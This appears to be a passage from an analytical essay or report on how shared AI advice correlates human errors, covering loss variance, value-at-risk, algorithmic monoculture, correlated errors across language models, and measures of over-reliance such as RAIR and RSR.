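The argument is strongest where equal treatment matters in itself. It is weaker as a defence of copying, because treating like cases alike includes telling them apart from unlike ones. If an AI has no data on sprinklers, it will give the same price to two warehouses that are identical except that one has a sprinkler system. Ten underwriters who copy it will agree with one another but treat one of the two customers unfairly. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also warn that pushing people towards agreement can silence minority views, and advise finding out where the variation comes from before trying to reduce it.

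### The variance of total losses

The variance of total losses is a better prospect for a risk manager, since it does rise when errors come together. Suppose a firm makes n decisions in a quarter, each has a chance p of being wrong, and each wrong decision costs the same. Let L be the number of wrong decisions and ρ the error correlation between any two of them. Then

Var(L) = n p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

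Each decision has a variance of p(1 − p), so the n variances add up to n p(1 − p). The rest of the total variance comes from the covariance of ρp(1 − p) between each decision and each of the n − 1 others. Hatmi (2026) bases his argument on this formula in *The Flattening*, an essay on AI and risk in organisations. Because ρ is multiplied by n − 1, a small correlation has a large effect on the total variance when a firm makes many decisions.

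Take a firm that makes 200 decisions a quarter. Without an AI, its staff get 12% of them wrong, independently of each other, so they make 24 mistakes in an average quarter, with a variance of about 21. With an AI they get only 5% wrong in an ordinary quarter. But in 8% of quarters something changes in the world that the AI has not learned about. It is then wrong about half the decisions, the staff follow it on 80% of those, and 40% of the quarter's decisions go wrong. (For simplicity, unaided staff cope with the change as well as ever.)

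With the AI, the firm's long-run error rate is 7.8%, or 15.6 mistakes a quarter, down from 24. But its errors now come in clusters, with a ρ of about 0.125, so the variance of its quarterly total is about 373, nearly eighteen times as high as before. At this error rate, even a ρ of 0.0024 would have been enough to cancel the fall in variance from making fewer mistakes.

Like the comparison with the ten underwriters, this one favors the unaided staff because it assumes their errors are completely independent, which is unlikely. If their errors had a correlation of 0.05, their variance would be 231, and the AI would make things worse only if it raised the correlation above about 0.076, which it still does in this example.

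### Records from calm periods

The formula gives a variance of 373 only when p and ρ describe all quarters, good and bad. A firm's own records cover only the quarters it has had. If none of those was bad, the firm will estimate p = 0.05 and ρ = 0, which gives a variance of 9.5.

If each quarter independently has an 8% chance of being bad, a firm with a two-year record, or eight quarters, has a 51% chance (0.92⁸) of having seen no bad ones. It would need a nine-year record, or 36 quarters, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and few firms will use the same AI for that long.

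The same difficulty affects value-at-risk, a standard risk figure in finance, which is the loss that a firm expects to exceed in only a small fraction of periods. For a 99% quarterly value-at-risk, the fraction is one quarter in a hundred. In the 200-decision example, counting losses in wrong decisions, the figures are as follows:

| | Without AI | With AI, calm quarters only | With AI, all quarters |
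|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong decisions | 24 | 10 | 15.6 |
| Variance | 21 | 9.5 | 373 |
| 99% value-at-risk | 35 | 18 | 88 |

A risk manager whose record covered only a calm period would report that the AI had cut value-at-risk roughly in half, when value-at-risk had risen to two and a half times its old level. Other figures taken from the same record, such as the worst loss to date and the normal range on a control chart, have the same fault.

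A two-year record contains seven calm quarters and one bad one 36% of the time, and the estimated variance is then above 600. Two-year records will therefore usually give an estimate of either around 10 or more than 600, and almost never one near the true variance of 373. Firms with the higher estimate may also decide that the bad quarter was a freak event and leave it out.

Value-at-risk can miss the problem even when the firm knows the true probabilities. If the AI failed in 0.5% of quarters instead of 8%, the 99% value-at-risk would be about 19, well below the 35 without an AI, because failures would occur in fewer than 1% of quarters. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of quarters, would still be higher with the AI, at about 50 compared with 37 without it. But a firm would need centuries of records to estimate it directly.

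Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Hatmi points out that many had come to use the same risk models and value-at-risk settings, which then failed everywhere at once.

### Hatmi's simulation

Hatmi simulated an organisation of 200 employees who make decisions with an AI each quarter, and compared it with the same organisation without one. With the AI, average errors fell by 38% and apparent productivity, the figure on a manager's dashboard, rose by 54%, but worst-case quarterly losses, at the 99th percentile, rose by 56%. Leaving out the crisis quarters barely changed the measured improvement in average errors, so a manager who watched only the average would have had little reason to worry.

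The numbers are memorable, and easy to mistake for findings about real firms. Hatmi wrote the essay as a master's-level student in mathematical statistics at Cambridge and entered it for a student risk prize in March 2026. He calls the simulation a "stress test, not a forecast", and its results follow from parameters that he chose. Four assumptions do most of the work:

- A crisis strikes in 8% of quarters. Hatmi took this rate from studies of how often IT projects fail catastrophically, not from data on AI failures.
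- The AI becomes unreliable in the same quarters in which an outside shock hits the organisation.
- A single common factor pushes everybody's errors in the same direction, as in the Vasicek model that bank regulators use for loans that default together.
- Most employees follow the AI. The share starts at 69% and reaches 80% after twenty quarters, while their own skill declines.

With crises in 8% of quarters, the 99th percentile is almost certain to be a crisis quarter. If crises came in fewer than 1% of quarters, worst-case losses by this measure might well have fallen. The coupling matters just as much, since an AI that failed in quiet quarters would do less damage. Hatmi tested how sensitive worst-case losses were to five features of the organisation, such as how heavily it relied on one AI provider and how similarly its employees thought. The most important feature changed worst-case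 losses by 13.7%. The five did not include the crisis rate or the coupling, which suggests that the 56% depends mainly on things he held fixed.

He acknowledges that conformity always reduces group accuracy in the simulation, although other research has found that people who influence each other without a central source can become more accurate. He still concludes that the model understates the risk, but it could just as easily overstate it.

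In one variant, where firms' employees are much better than the AI at the tasks it handles badly, average errors rise by 23% with the AI while apparent productivity rises by 18%. A firm that measured only output would miss the problem, but counting errors would reveal it. The loss is therefore less well hidden than Hatmi suggests in presenting this as the most extreme case of concealment.

The simulation shows that average errors can fall while tail losses rise, under assumptions that are not absurd. The 200-decision example shows the same thing more simply. How often this happens in real organisations is an open question.

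### Repairing the measures

The simplest fix is to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. The image-classification study's formula for accuracy with advice, which Berger and colleagues also use, shows why. Only one of its terms covers these cases. It is the chance that the AI is wrong and the person, who would have been right alone, keeps their own answer. When the AI is usually right, that term is a small part of total accuracy.

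Suppose that the dermatologists in two clinics diagnose 80% of moles correctly without help, and that both clinics use an AI that diagnoses 90% correctly. In the first clinic they copy the AI, so they are also correct on 90%. In the second they accept two thirds of the AI's correct advice when they would have been wrong alone, and a quarter of its wrong advice when they would have been right alone. They too are correct on 90% of moles: 72% where they and the AI would both be right, 12% where they accept the AI's correction, and 6% where they reject its wrong advice. On the moles that the AI gets wrong, the first clinic's dermatologists are never correct, while the second clinic's are correct 60% of the time. If the second clinic's dermatologists make independent errors apart from the AI's influence, any two of them disagree on 16% of moles. Those in the first clinic never disagree, so a noise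 audit would rank that clinic higher.

Spread is also informative when measured only on cases the AI got wrong. If people disagreed on such a case, at least some of them did not follow the AI. If they all gave the same wrong answer, they probably either followed the AI or made the same mistake on their own. Comparing them with people who judge the same cases without the AI helps to distinguish these two explanations.

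Studying cases where the AI was wrong requires knowing the outcomes, and a good AI makes few errors. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in every thousand cases, and an organisation may learn the true outcome in only some of those. Deliberately inserting errors into the AI's recommendations is one way to get more cases.

When several people judge the same case, an organisation can report the error of their average alongside their spread. The ten underwriters' average became less accurate as their spread fell, so reporting only the spread would make the result look excellent. An insurer that normally gives each claim to one underwriter could have several judge a sample of claims, then report both measures once it knows the final costs.

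The variance of total losses needs a different fix, because no calculation can recover the losses of a bad quarter from a record that doesn't include one. But the AI makes some mistakes even in quarters without large losses, and a firm can count how often its staff follow them. It can then estimate the losses if the AI were suddenly wrong far more often. In the 200-decision example, if the AI is wrong on 100 decisions in a quarter, staff who follow 80% of its wrong advice make 80 mistakes as a result, and staff who follow 40% make 40. This estimate assumes a failure rate for the AI and assumes that staff would keep following wrong advice at the same rate, though they may behave differently when the AI fails. The firm should report both assumptions with the estimated loss.

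## Similar outputs and shared errors

Ten doctors who give a patient the same diagnosis have produced identical answers, but they share an error only if the diagnosis is wrong. Most studies of homogenisation measure similarity, which does not require knowing the right answers. Measuring shared errors does require this, and the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions.

### How studies score similarity

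Much of this research is about creative work. A common way to compare stories is with text embeddings. A language model turns each story into a long list of numbers, and stories about similar things get similar lists. The similarity of two stories is the cosine of the angle between their lists a and b, a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the stories have little in common. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs measures how much the group's stories differ.

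*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 293 people wrote short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Evaluators found the AI-assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off with the AI but the stories become less varied overall.

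Other studies count unique ideas. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which Lee and Chung randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea, for example for a gift or for a new use of a household item. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with somebody else's, and nine people independently called their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today reports that all the ideas from people without AI were unique. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

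The share of ideas that are unique depends on how many ideas there are, because each additional idea may overlap with another. Comparisons of this share are fair only between groups with the same number of ideas.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

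| People with AI compared with people alone | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of individual ideas | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 21 |
| Diversity of ideas | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 | 6 |

The loss of diversity is about three times as large as the gain in creativity, and it depends less on any single result. It stays between −0.66 and −0.95 whichever result is left out, while leaving out certain results makes the gain in creativity statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the six results on diversity come from only four studies with 1,017 participants, and they vary far more than chance would explain, so the average may not be a good guide to any particular setting.

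One large experiment had the opposite result. Gilbert and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people for an idea after showing them ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants. Seeing many AI ideas did not change individual creativity, but it made the collection of ideas more diverse. This may be because the comparison group saw other people's ideas, which can also make people think alike.

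How an organisation sets up the AI also matters. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment using 300 story plots generated by an AI playing ten different characters. Writers who received these plots wrote stories that were about as diverse as those of people working alone. The paper therefore suggests that the loss of diversity may come from giving everyone the same AI in the same way. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier studies for testing only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users.

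### Similarity when there is a right answer

Whether similar outputs are a problem depends on the task. A company choosing one idea for a new toy gains little from getting the same castle nine times. Nine doctors reading the same scan should ideally give the same answer, provided it is right, but a similarity score doesn't measure whether it is.

People tend to agree more as they become more accurate, even when they judge cases independently. Two people who are each right on 60% of yes-or-no cases, with independent errors, agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them. If training improves both to 95%, they agree on 90.5%. A study that measured only agreement would report a large increase in homogenisation, although the correlation between their errors is still zero.

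Embedding similarity can also misjudge whether two texts reach the same decision. Two radiology reports that differ only in the word "no" before "sign of a tumour" will usually get a high similarity score, because their wording and subject are nearly the same. Two reports that reach the same diagnosis in different styles may get a lower score. To find out whether an AI was making its radiologists' decisions more alike, a hospital would first have to extract the decisions from the reports.

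### Error correlation

For numerical estimates, a judge's error on a case is the estimate minus the true value. The error correlation between judges i and j is

ρ = Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) / √(Var(eᵢ) Var(eⱼ))

over many cases. It is 0 if one judge's error gives no linear clue to the other's, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together in proportion. For decisions that are simply right or wrong, let e be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and let qᵢ and qⱼ be the two error rates. Then

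ρ = (P(both wrong) − qᵢqⱼ) / √(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) qⱼ(1 − qⱼ))

Suppose two dermatologists each get 10% of moles wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of moles. If both are wrong on 5.5%, the correlation between their errors is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5.

This calculation should be done separately for malignant and benign moles because statistical independence has to be "given the truth". Suppose two dermatologists each miss 20% of malignant moles and wrongly flag 2% of benign ones, half of all moles are malignant, and their errors are independent within each type. Pooling the two types gives a correlation of about 0.08 between their errors, only because both dermatologists find malignant moles harder.

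Some researchers measure how often two judges agree and then correct for chance. If two dermatologists are each right on 90% of moles and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of moles. A pair whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 will do so on 91%. Cohen's kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Kappa equals the error correlation ρ whenever both judges have the same error rate. It removes the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself, so it can be used to compare a pair of experts with a pair of beginners.

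Errors can be highly correlated without an AI causing it, since some cases mislead everyone. An organisation that keeps first opinions can calculate ρ for those and for the final decisions, and see how much it rises. It also needs to report average error, because ρ measures how errors vary together around each judge's own average. If every underwriter prices every fire £30,000 too low, that shared bias does not change ρ.

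### The effective number of judges

Suppose n unbiased judges have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The average of their estimates has a squared error of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m fully independent judges who are individually just as accurate has a squared error of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

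In the underwriters' example, each final estimate has an error variance of 80, of which 64 comes from the AI and is common to all ten. The correlation between their errors is therefore 64/80 = 0.8, and the ten underwriters count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

| Weight on the AI | Squared error of each estimate | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Squared error of the average |
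|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.286 | 212 | 0.04 | 7.4 | 28.6 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 65.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The effective number falls as the weight on the AI rises, but the group's error falls at first and then rises. An insurer that tried to maximize the effective number would ban the AI and lose the reduction in error from 40 to 28.6. A manager who sees ten signatures on a valuation can instead use the number to estimate how many independent opinions they are equivalent to.

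The loss of independence also depends on how correlated the underwriters' errors were before they used the AI. If that correlation was 0.3, the ten of them were already equivalent to only 2.7 independent underwriters. Following the AI at a weight of 0.8 reduces that to 1.1, so most of the drop from ten to 1.1 was there before the AI was used.

### When competing firms share an algorithm

Shared errors also do damage in ways that don't involve averaging. Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. The usual fear is that an unexpected shock will make them all fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm without any shock, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm used before.

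In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The firms' own rankings contain independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Here is a small case. Three candidates are worth 20, 10 and 0 points to either firm. A ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. Each wrong pair multiplies its probability by 0.5 in a firm's own ranking and by 0.46 in the algorithm's. The algorithm is therefore slightly better, and puts the best candidate first 60% of the time instead of 57%. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows:

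| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 12.41 | 12.29 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 12.77 | 12.36 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whether or not its rival uses it. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 12.36 each, less than the 12.41 each would have had if neither had used it.

The general proof has a similar structure. It starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as a firm's own ranking. If the first firm to hire has used the algorithm, the second does better with its own ranking, because a fresh look at the remaining candidates adds new information. (A committee making two hires could likewise benefit from ranking the candidates again the next day before making the second one.) As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm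 or its own ranking. The firm would do better still if neither firm used the algorithm, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain if the algorithm disappeared. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm has a strict reason to adopt it, even though both would still be better off without it.

The theorem shows only that an algorithm with this effect exists. In the three-candidate case, the loss is less than half a percent, and a much better algorithm would make both firms better off.

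### Failing the same person everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan were concerned with the firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look instead at the applicants, and define outcome homogenisation by how often one person fails with every decision-maker. For k decision-makers,

H = P(all k fail the same person) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

where q is each one's failure rate. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors were independent, 0.1% of these applicants would be refused by all three. If the real figure is 2%, H is 20. A value of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than the separate failure rates predict.

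Bommasani and colleagues used this measure to test whether systems that share parts fail the same people. On three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation. Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Keeping the shared model fixed and training only a simple classifier on top of it produced more homogeneous outcomes than retraining the model for each task.

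Bommasani and colleagues allow a "failure" to be either an error or a refusal, and this choice determines whether H measures shared errors or similar outputs. If three lenders each refuse exactly the 10% of applicants who would not repay, counting refusals gives H = 0.1/0.001 = 100, although none of the lenders has made an error. They acknowledge this and accept that some people can justifiably fail everywhere.

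The ratio is also hard to compare across systems. Three identical lenders have an H of 100 if each is wrong 10% of the time, but an H of 10,000 if each is wrong 1% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues found little relation between H and accuracy in their data, but it would still be sensible to report how often every system fails the same person.

### Is monoculture so bad?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics of algorithmic monoculture have overstated their case. Raghavan also helped prove the theorem about the two firms. They mostly discuss hiring, and assume that algorithms rank all the candidates and make the final choice.

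They reject the objection that a shared algorithm shuts people out. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be jobless however the firms choose. If firms share a ranking, the next firm can hire the second-ranked candidate because the first has already been hired. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. A shared algorithm could still exclude an entire social group if it ranked all of them last. But separate algorithms can also leave a whole group jobless, even if none of them ranks that group last, and discrimination is easier to find when only one algorithm is responsible.

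This reply answers the objection based on how many people every firm screens out, because the firms still have the same number of vacancies. It depends on places being limited, and on one person's taking a place keeping someone else out of it. Hedden and Raghavan think that lending and college admissions are similar enough to hiring for the reply to apply, but they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. In medicine, if every clinic's AI misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

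People have also suggested to Hedden and Raghavan that a single algorithm leaves applicants with too little control over their prospects, or gives them one big target to game. They find considerations on both sides of each argument. Applying to many firms helps more when the firms judge differently, but wealthier people can usually send more applications. An algorithm that averages many different assessments would be harder to game than one that uses a single test.

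They take the argument from the wisdom of crowds more seriously, and have three replies. First, real decision-makers make correlated errors, so there is less independence to lose than the theorems assume. Second, firms that can choose their sources of information will look for good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Under the assumptions of one model they discuss, this keeps the total value of the hires to at least half of the best possible. Third, a single algorithm can combine many assessments. They simulated 1,000 candidates and compared three systems: one noisy ranking for all firms, a separate noisy ranking for each firm, and one ranking that averaged all the separate ones. The averaged ranking produced the best hires, followed closely by the separate rankings, and the single noisy ranking came last.

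The averaged ranking works for the same reason that the insurer did best by pooling ten first opinions and adding the AI once, and it also requires separate assessments. Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining the views of hiring managers would mean asking every manager, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. The difficulty is worse if the managers have all seen an AI's ranking before forming a view, because asking them will not recover the opinions they would otherwise have had.

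Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning over time perhaps the most compelling. An algorithm that always picks what currently looks best may drop a good option early and never correct the mistake. Using several separate algorithms gives more chances to recover from an unlucky start. They prove that, over a long enough period, a single algorithm of this kind is more likely to misidentify the better of two options. In a hiring simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate algorithms again did better than one equally good shared algorithm, but a shared algorithm that began with everybody's information made the best hires. They add that large platforms deliberately try out uncertain options, and that users who ignore the recommendations can provide useful variety.

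They therefore mainly defend a well-designed monoculture, and their argument is theoretical. It does not apply to an organisation where all the staff follow one ordinary AI and nobody records the staff's own assessments.

### Whether several AIs restore independence

A natural remedy is to use more than one AI. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be "foolish not to try five models" when looking for ideas. For decisions with a right answer, the benefit depends on how correlated the models' errors are.

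With ten separate and fully independent AIs, the underwriters' group error was 8. If the errors of each pair of AIs instead have a correlation of r, the group error is 8 + 57.6r. It exceeds 40, the group error without AI, when r is above about 0.56.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar real models' mistakes are. They used the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they checked whether the models had chosen the same answer. This avoids counting agreement on right answers as dependence.

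| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More surprisingly, so did models that were more accurate, even after allowing for company and architecture. Buying models from two companies evidently does not guarantee independent answers. Two models with no publicly known link, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

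Some of the overlap presumably comes from the questions. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer, which people answering independently would choose too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, but their measure treats them all alike. The 60% cannot be used as ρ in the formula for the effective number of judges, because it leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. The models date from 2024 or earlier. If the link with accuracy has held since then, today's models may be more alike in their errors, but that needs a new measurement.

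Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 real CVs for 30 jobs. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms instead used different language models to pick their top quarter, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor candidates. In a further simulation where each firm had one job to fill, the firms together hired the best people when they used the latest model from each company. Those models were more correlated than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

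Using different models helps least when the same thing is missing from all their training data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how often several models are all wrong about one case, and separate two causes. The first is chance events in training, in which case training a model again on the same data can produce a different answer. The second is a gap in the data. If the data contain no example of some rare group, every model may be wrong about the same member of that group. Suppose a group makes up one in a thousand people. A random sample of 1,000 people misses it 37% of the time, and training five models on that sample does not help. A sample of 3,000 misses it 5% of the time.

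In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use advice from several AIs. In the main part of their experiment, 260 online workers in Japan predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. Each worker judged 50 cases of one kind, giving a first opinion, seeing advice from one, three or five AIs, and then making a final decision. The workers' first opinions were right about 64% of the time, and each AI was right in exactly 70% of the cases.

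Three advisers were better than one for predicting income, where average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and for dating, where the median rose from 64% to 68%. The difference for reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. Either the advisers shared errors, or people failed to use the extra advice, or both.

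Agreement among the advisers had a strong effect. The table shows how often people in Tsuchiya and Baba's groups with three advisers kept a correct first opinion when most of the advisers were wrong.

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser seems to have been enough to make many people trust their own judgment. But people also corrected more of their mistakes when the advice was unanimous. On income, people who had started out wrong switched to the right answer 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it, and 46% of the time when only two did. When five advisers were closely split, people's accuracy did not improve significantly over their first opinions.

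The advisers were decision trees, which are small statistical models, rather than separate language models. All the trees were built from the same 500 past cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba chose the trees so that their predictions would differ. People who consult several commercial chatbots may see unanimous answers more often, and that agreement may come from shared errors.

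The value of a unanimous panel depends on whether its members err independently, as with the ten fire investigators. When three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 93% of the time. Three copies of one adviser always agree, so they are still right only 70% of the time. An organisation can tell whether its advisers err independently only by checking their errors on past cases with known outcomes, ideally before paying for more than one adviser.

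## Following right and wrong advice

An employer can easily count how often staff agree with an AI and how often staff are right, but neither figure measures what staff do when the AI is wrong. Suppose a dermatologist classifies photographs of 100 moles as malignant or benign, first alone and then with an AI's label beside each one. The AI labels 90 correctly.

| Right answers | AI right (90 moles) | AI wrong (10 moles) | All 100 moles |
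|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist alone | 70 | 6 | 76 |
| Dermatologist with the AI | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Copying every label | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Her accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, the same as if she had copied every AI label. She went against the AI on four moles, but she was right on two and wrong on two, so her overrides did not change the total. On the ten moles that the AI got wrong, her accuracy fell from 60% to 20%.

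### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases where the person's final decision matches the AI's output. The dermatologist's rate is 96%, because she and the AI are both right on 88 moles and both wrong on 8. But her decisions already matched the AI's on 74 moles before she saw any labels. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, therefore treats the agreement rate as a measure of agreement, not reliance.

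The switch fraction is instead based on the person's first opinion. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. The dermatologist and the AI initially disagreed on 26 moles, 20 where the AI was right and 6 where it was wrong. If she never changed a first opinion that matched the AI's, she switched on 18 of the 20 and 4 of the 6, so her switch fraction is 22/26, or 85%.

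Two colleagues with the same first opinions could also switch on 22 moles, but on different ones:

| | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Agreement rate | Switch fraction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less discerning colleague | 16 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 96% | 85% | 86% |
| The dermatologist | 18 of 20 | 4 of 6 | 96% | 85% | 90% |
| More discerning colleague | 20 of 20 | 2 of 6 | 96% | 85% | 94% |

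All three people have the same agreement rate and the same switch fraction, but one follows every wrong label she initially disagreed with, while another rejects most such labels.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final decision − first opinion| / |AI's recommendation − first opinion|

A weight of 0 means that the person kept their original estimate, and 1 usually means that they adopted the AI's figure. The three house appraisers all had a weight of 0.5, although following the AI helped two of them and misled the third. Because the formula uses absolute values, an appraiser who moved the same distance away from the AI's estimate would also score 0.5. On a yes-or-no question, the weight of advice shows only whether the person switched answers.

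### Separating right advice from wrong

Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the newer way of scoring reliance, proposed a pair of measures that treat right and wrong advice separately. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and it is the share in which the person keeps the right answer. For the dermatologist,

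RAIR = 18/20 = 90%

RSR = 2/6 = 33%

Her over-reliance rate is 1 − RSR, or 67%. The older scheme also counts shared errors, which would raise the rate to 8/10, or 80%.

RAIR and RSR need to appear together, because someone can score 100% on either one without judging the advice. Copying every label gives a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and ignoring the AI gives the reverse. A person who follows a random 70% of the labels they disagree with will have a RAIR of about 70% and an RSR of about 30%. For anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, the two add up to about 100%, however much advice they take. The dermatologist's add up to 123%, so she can tell the difference to some extent. Her less discerning colleague's add up to 80%.

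Another measure is the change in accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong. Here accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, a drop of 40 percentage points. If the person never corrects their own initial errors on these cases after seeing the AI's advice, the drop equals their accuracy without the AI on these cases multiplied by their over-reliance rate (60% × 67%). Researchers can use this measure without collecting a first opinion from each person, by comparing people who saw the wrong advice with others who judged the same cases without it.

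Someone with few right answers to lose can score well on both RSR and the change in accuracy. Suppose another dermatologist, working alone, is right on only one of the ten cases the AI gets wrong, and she keeps that answer when she sees the AI's label. Her RSR is 100% and her accuracy has not fallen, but she is still wrong on the other nine. A lasting loss of skill could therefore improve these scores, so anyone who reports them should also report accuracy without the AI.

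RSR also tends to rest on few cases. The dermatologist judged 100 moles, but only six count towards her RSR, and a 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 6 runs from about 10% to 70%. Campagner and colleagues note this weakness in measures that use only some decisions, and prefer odds ratios based on all of them. They applied their own measures to four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but in the study of MRI scans, the odds that a clinician stuck to a wrong diagnosis were about seven times the odds that they accepted a right correction. For the dermatologist, the same ratio is about 0.09.

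### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

To improve the dermatologist's results, an employer needs to know whether she follows the AI too often or on the wrong moles. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these two problems by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person each are to be right, given everything visible in the case.

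Suppose that the photographs were clear in 20 of the 26 disagreements and blurred in 6, and that the AI was right on 19 of the clear ones and 1 of the blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI when the photograph is clear and keeps the dermatologist's first opinion when it is blurred. Out of 100 moles, that gives 70 + 19 + 5 = 94 right answers, which is the rational benchmark in this framework. The rational baseline is the number of right answers the ideal decision-maker would get by always using the source that is more accurate overall. Here that source is the AI, so the baseline is 90.

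The dermatologist followed the AI on 22 of the 26 disagreements. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow it exactly as often, the best choice would be to follow it on all 20 clear photographs and on 2 of the blurred ones, picked at random. The ideal decision-maker would then get about 92.7 answers right on average.

| | Disagreements where the AI's label prevails | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
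| Ideal decision-maker | 20 of 26 | 94 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as she does | 22 of 26 | 92.7 |
| The dermatologist | 22 of 26 | 90 |
| Always the AI | 26 of 26 | 90 |

The dermatologist falls four right answers short of the ideal. About 1.3 of the four are reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The other 2.7 are discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong moles. The framework divides both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is also four here, so a third of the possible gain is lost to reliance and two thirds to discrimination. Telling her how accurate the AI is might reduce reliance loss, but it would do less for discrimination loss. To reduce that, she needs a reason to look harder at each photograph or a better display of the evidence.

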